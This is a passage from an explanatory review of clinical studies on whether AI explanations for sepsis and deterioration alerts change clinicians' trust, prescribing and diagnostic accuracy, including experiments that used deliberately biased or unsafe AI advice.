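Many people who argue for explanations assume that clinicians will read them and make better decisions as a result. Researchers have examined this through interviews, surveys of staff who use alerts, and experiments, but they have measured different things. A doctor may want explanations, or say that they raise her trust, and still treat patients as before. An explanation may also change her decision without improving it. Only a few studies have checked whether clinicians' decisions were correct.

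### Conflicting reasons for a correct alert

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. Each saw a prototype of the Queensland deterioration software with correct alerts for two patients. One was the patient from the earlier example, for whom only one of two explanation methods listed the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

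Most participants accepted the disagreement, apparently because they did not plan to rely on the reasons. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation would prompt them to review the patient, or that they would weigh it alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, since staff have to find out what is wrong anyway. One senior doctor saw no problem with conflicting reasons, but said that information out of context could make a doctor less certain.

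Ten participants wanted useful data such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine facts such as length of stay. This is a problem for models like the boosted trees that Brankovic and colleagues tested, which often relied on length of stay. An explanation that left it out would be more useful to staff but less faithful to the model.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, a case is complex or the user is junior, and that they matter less as staff get to know the tool. The evidence is stronger for complexity than for experience. Six participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the case or decision is, but only two said it depends on the clinician's experience. One of those two was a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues, and only three participants were junior themselves. No participant reported using AI-based decision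 support at work, so they could only guess how their trust would change over time.

A more serious limitation is that every prediction was correct. Participants could overlook a strange reason because they knew that the patient had deteriorated. A ward nurse who receives an alert does not know whether the patient will deteriorate, and most alerts are false. If a reason looks wrong to her, she may take it as a sign that the alert is wrong too.

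### Trust without explanations

Staff at Duke University Hospital have used a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, that gives no reasons for its predictions. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it for the emergency department in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. An anthropologist with separate funding interviewed 27 clinicians, technical staff and managers and spent more than 30 hours observing work at the hospital.

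The developers left explanations out for several reasons. Hospitals treat sepsis in a standard way whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about which patients have it. The developers also doubted that users could reliably understand how the neural network turned its inputs into a score. They gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that described the model's purpose, accuracy and limits, and warned that the model does not explain high scores.

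They tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on the hospital's own records and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. Four clinicians who had helped with the design used the system during a three-month silent period and later helped train others. A committee met monthly to deal with staff complaints. The hospital had good reason to be careful, since an earlier alert had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications.

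Sepsis Watch shows its scores to a rapid response nurse, who phones the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. About one in five patients flagged as high risk had sepsis. The nurses began reading the patient's chart before phoning, without being told to, because doctors asked questions. The doctors therefore got reasons for the call, but these were about the patient rather than the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output does not, and that connecting the output to the decision takes a lot of work.

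Staff may have overestimated the model early in the pilot, and they adjusted as they gained experience. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 of the emergency doctors and rapid response nurses. Most of them knew little about machine learning, and their trust depended on how accurate and useful the system had seemed in their own work. But personal experience can mislead. A nurse who sees ten alerts will see two patients with sepsis on average, but she has about a one in ten chance of seeing none, and may then decide that the system is worthless.

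### An explanation that clinicians had no time to read

TREWS, another sepsis system, can explain its alerts by showing how important each input was. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to look at the explanations and did not think that understanding the reasons for one alert would change their decision. Some wrongly believed that the software simply checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits, but they used it anyway.

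These clinicians trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, because colleagues or department heads recommended it, or because they knew of studies that had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own, which is the kind of information the US model card disclosed.

Clinicians also valued being able to check an alert by examining the patient. At their request, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. This made alerts easier to confirm but reduced the warning time. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

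The users' lack of interest in explanations may partly reflect the quality of the alerts. In a later study of TREWS at five hospitals, staff recorded an assessment for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. Staff who receive mostly false alerts may have more need for a quick way to tell which ones to ignore. Several of the clinicians also worried about overreliance. One had seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing patients themselves.

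### What CONCERN's users wanted to know

Users of CONCERN, the system that scores patients from nurses' record-keeping, were more interested in its reasons. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers, including doctors, who had used it for one to six months. A screen behind the coloured icon shows how much each of five input categories contributed to the prediction.

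Clinicians said they wanted to see the reasons for a score before deciding whether to trust it. But one doctor who suggested reviewing the reasons was not sure there was a way to see them, which suggests that this doctor seldom or never opened the screen that shows them. Some of the interest in reasons may also come from the study's design, because Schwartz and colleagues based their questions on a theory that understanding is one source of trust.

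The difference from TREWS also has practical causes. A sepsis alert points to a standard treatment, and the version of TREWS that Henry and colleagues studied waited until staff could confirm the problem. A yellow circle on a patient list doesn't point to a standard treatment, and it can appear before staff can confirm a problem. Few doctors have learned to interpret the timing of a nurse's comments.

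CONCERN's users trusted it more when the colour matched their own impression of the patient. One nurse said she would trust it less if a patient who worried her had a green icon. In the Australian study, 12 of the 14 participants also linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. But a clinician who believes a score only when it confirms what she already thinks will learn little from it. Agreement can still help clinicians persuade others. The same nurse imagined using a red icon as evidence when asking for more help for a patient.

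People who helped develop Sepsis Watch, TREWS and CONCERN took part in the research on those systems, and clinicians may have been polite to these researchers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how staff form an opinion than of how good the systems are.

### Surveys after real alerts

In interviews, clinicians have to remember or imagine what they do. For *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019), Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues instead surveyed clinicians about individual sepsis alerts soon after each one fired. Among those who responded, 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other prescribers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient.

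An interim report on this survey, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, helps to explain why the figures were so low. It covered 247 alerts, and 132 nurses and 83 prescribers answered within six hours. Only 20% of the nurses and 10% of the prescribers had found anything new when they responded, and most of both groups had not changed their view of the patient's risk. Staff who disliked the alerts complained that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about had triggered them. An explanation might have helped staff dismiss such an alert faster, but avoiding the interruption would have required a better model.

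The share of prescribers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. They may have come to agree with the alert as the illness developed. However, only 30 prescribers answered the second survey, and those who had found the alert useful may have been more willing to reply.

*Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* reports 114 responses about another sepsis alert. Clinicians with up to five years of experience found the alert more useful than their more experienced colleagues did. This fits the view that junior staff gain most from decision support, but they may also be less able to recognise a bad alert.

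Even clinicians who know about an alert may not use the information attached to it. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), 80 trainee doctors knew about their hospital's sepsis alert, but only nine had ever used the sepsis advisor linked to it, and 23 did not know they could open the advisor from the alert. An explanation that takes an extra click could easily go unused too.

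### Three kinds of explanation

Brown and colleagues compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules in an online study of nurses and doctors from two university health systems. Of the 62 who started, 39 finished, taking 48 minutes on average. The researchers altered real records to create five invented patients at high risk of deterioration. For each patient, participants first chose the five readings they thought most important. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise their list after each one.

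After each explanation, they rated their agreement with statements such as that it had raised their trust in the model. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Improved understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
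| Average changes to the list of five readings | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but 0.54 is only about halfway between neutral and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the study, attributions still scored highest for trust, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

The comparison also gave attributions an advantage. The attribution display always showed the five readings with the largest contributions, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it usually contained more readings than the other two displays. Participants may have preferred it for the extra information rather than for the type of explanation.

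The changes to the lists are more informative than the ratings because they record what participants did. They show that explanations influenced what clinicians considered important, though each explanation led to less than one change on average. The researchers had no correct list for comparison, so they could not tell whether the new lists were better. As in the Australian study, every patient was high-risk, so participants never had to decide whether to reject an alert.

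Doctors rated explanations as more important after seeing them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that doctors use explanations to reason about a diagnosis, whereas nurses more often follow set procedures. They also recommend showing several types of explanation together, although only 18 of the 39 participants wanted this. Thirty participants preferred to see only the most important readings in an attribution. A shortened list is easier to read, but in Caruana and colleagues' readmission examples the top six reasons explained less than a third of the increase in risk.

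### Do explanations change prescriptions?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor considered 16 cases on a computer. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most.

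The AI's suggestion changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. Fluid prescriptions differed from the doses that doctors chose without help by an average of 90 ml an hour with the suggestion alone and 85 ml an hour with the explained one. For the other drug, the average difference was the same either way. Doctors also spent about as long on each case with an explanation as without one, so they may have barely read the explanations.

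Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 out of 5 and senior doctors at 2.0, and some commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow explained advice than those who did not. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers can rely on clinicians' own reports to measure the effect of an explanation. This is a problem for much of the evidence from interviews and ratings, including most of Brown and colleagues' results.

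The experiment could not show whether explanations improved prescribing, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. The average shift in dose could also hide opposite effects, if an explanation persuaded some doctors to accept the AI's dose and others to reject it.

Reading scans is a better test of accuracy because each scan has a correct answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding this explanation was not statistically significant, and it might overstate the benefit because the surgeons saw the explanation last, after they had already considered each scan. The review rated only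 eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

### Explanations of a biased model

These experiments leave open whether explanations help when the software is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

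Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations and 231 to see only the predictions, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were heat maps of the X-rays.

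Without AI, participants were right about 73% of the time, as Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how that accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | About −9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a gain that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Yet the maps often showed clearly that something was wrong. For one patient, the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys. This result supports Ghassemi and colleagues' objection that a heat map leaves the doctor to judge whether the model used the image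 sensibly.

Bad advice harmed diagnosis much more than good advice improved it. On these averages, a model without explanations would improve diagnosis overall only if it gave sound predictions for at least 80% of patients. With explanations, the figure would be about 67%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the study was not precise enough to establish it.

Deterioration alerts usually come with explanations in words rather than heat maps, which might make a bias easier to notice. A doctor who reads that a prediction of pneumonia is based mainly on the patient's age may be more suspicious than one who sees a heat map highlighting a bone. However, old age makes many illnesses more likely, so the doctor could just as easily find the reason convincing.

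Nagendran and colleagues describe earlier studies that also found little protection against bad AI advice. When 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice about a skin problem, only 10% disagreed with it. In a study of software that recommends psychiatric drugs, explanations did not prevent clinicians from being misled by deliberately bad recommendations.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

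Doctors did much better in a more realistic experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. The researchers presented the recommendations as coming from AI but had made them all up, and two of the six were unsafe.

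The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion. When the nurse, following a script, then argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

The explanations do not seem to have been responsible. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data glanced at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones. But when a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look more often at the explanation, or back at the chart or the monitor. They had probably noticed at once that the dose was far from the one they had just chosen. Because everyone saw explanations, the experiment cannot show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without explanations.

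Several features of the experiment made the bad advice easy to spot. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. In pilot tests, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The doctors also chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a harder task, because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

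The doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5 of every 100 recommendations on a real unit were unsafe, then at the rates in the experiment doctors would stop about four of those and 28 of the 95 safe ones. Some of the 28 could be reasonable disagreements about an uncertain dose, but doctors this cautious would also reject a lot of good advice.

### Matching trust to accuracy

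A clinician's trust is well calibrated if she follows software when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires both right and wrong advice. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers also need to compare decisions made with and without them:

| Study | Included advice known to be wrong | Compared advice with and without explanations | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
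| Rahman and colleagues | No | No | Opinions |
| Brown and colleagues | No | Only in the choice of important readings | Reported trust and understanding |
| Nagendran and colleagues | No, the best dose is unknown | Yes | Doses prescribed |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Correct diagnoses |
| Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | Advice stopped |

Only Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had both features, so it provides the strongest evidence on whether explanations prevent overreliance, even though it studied diagnosis and its heat maps look nothing like a ward alert.

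Across the studies, clinicians like short explanations, and advice can influence them with or without reasons. The results differ on how much an explanation adds. Participants in Brown and colleagues' study said explanations raised their trust, while Nagendran and colleagues found no extra effect on prescriptions. Both results could be right, because a doctor can feel more confident about advice she would have followed anyway.

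Greater trust is also a doubtful goal for deterioration alerts. If an explanation made nurses trust every alert more, they would respond more readily to false alerts as well as true ones. Greater trust would not help patients who deteriorated without setting off an alert, and it might harm them if nurses came to rely on alerts and checked patients without one less carefully.

Explanations may be more useful for spotting faulty data than for spotting faulty models. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a simple model that displayed the inputs behind each score. Its developers found that clinicians could discount a prediction based on a wrongly recorded breathing rate. The model could not distinguish patients using a breathing mask for long-standing sleep apnoea from those using one for sudden respiratory failure, but a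 doctor who saw the mask listed as a reason could do so immediately.

This kind of check is much easier for a clinician than judging whether a neural network has learned a sensible pattern. But the developers did not measure how often clinicians caught such errors, and none of the five studies in the table tested an alert caused by a faulty reading.
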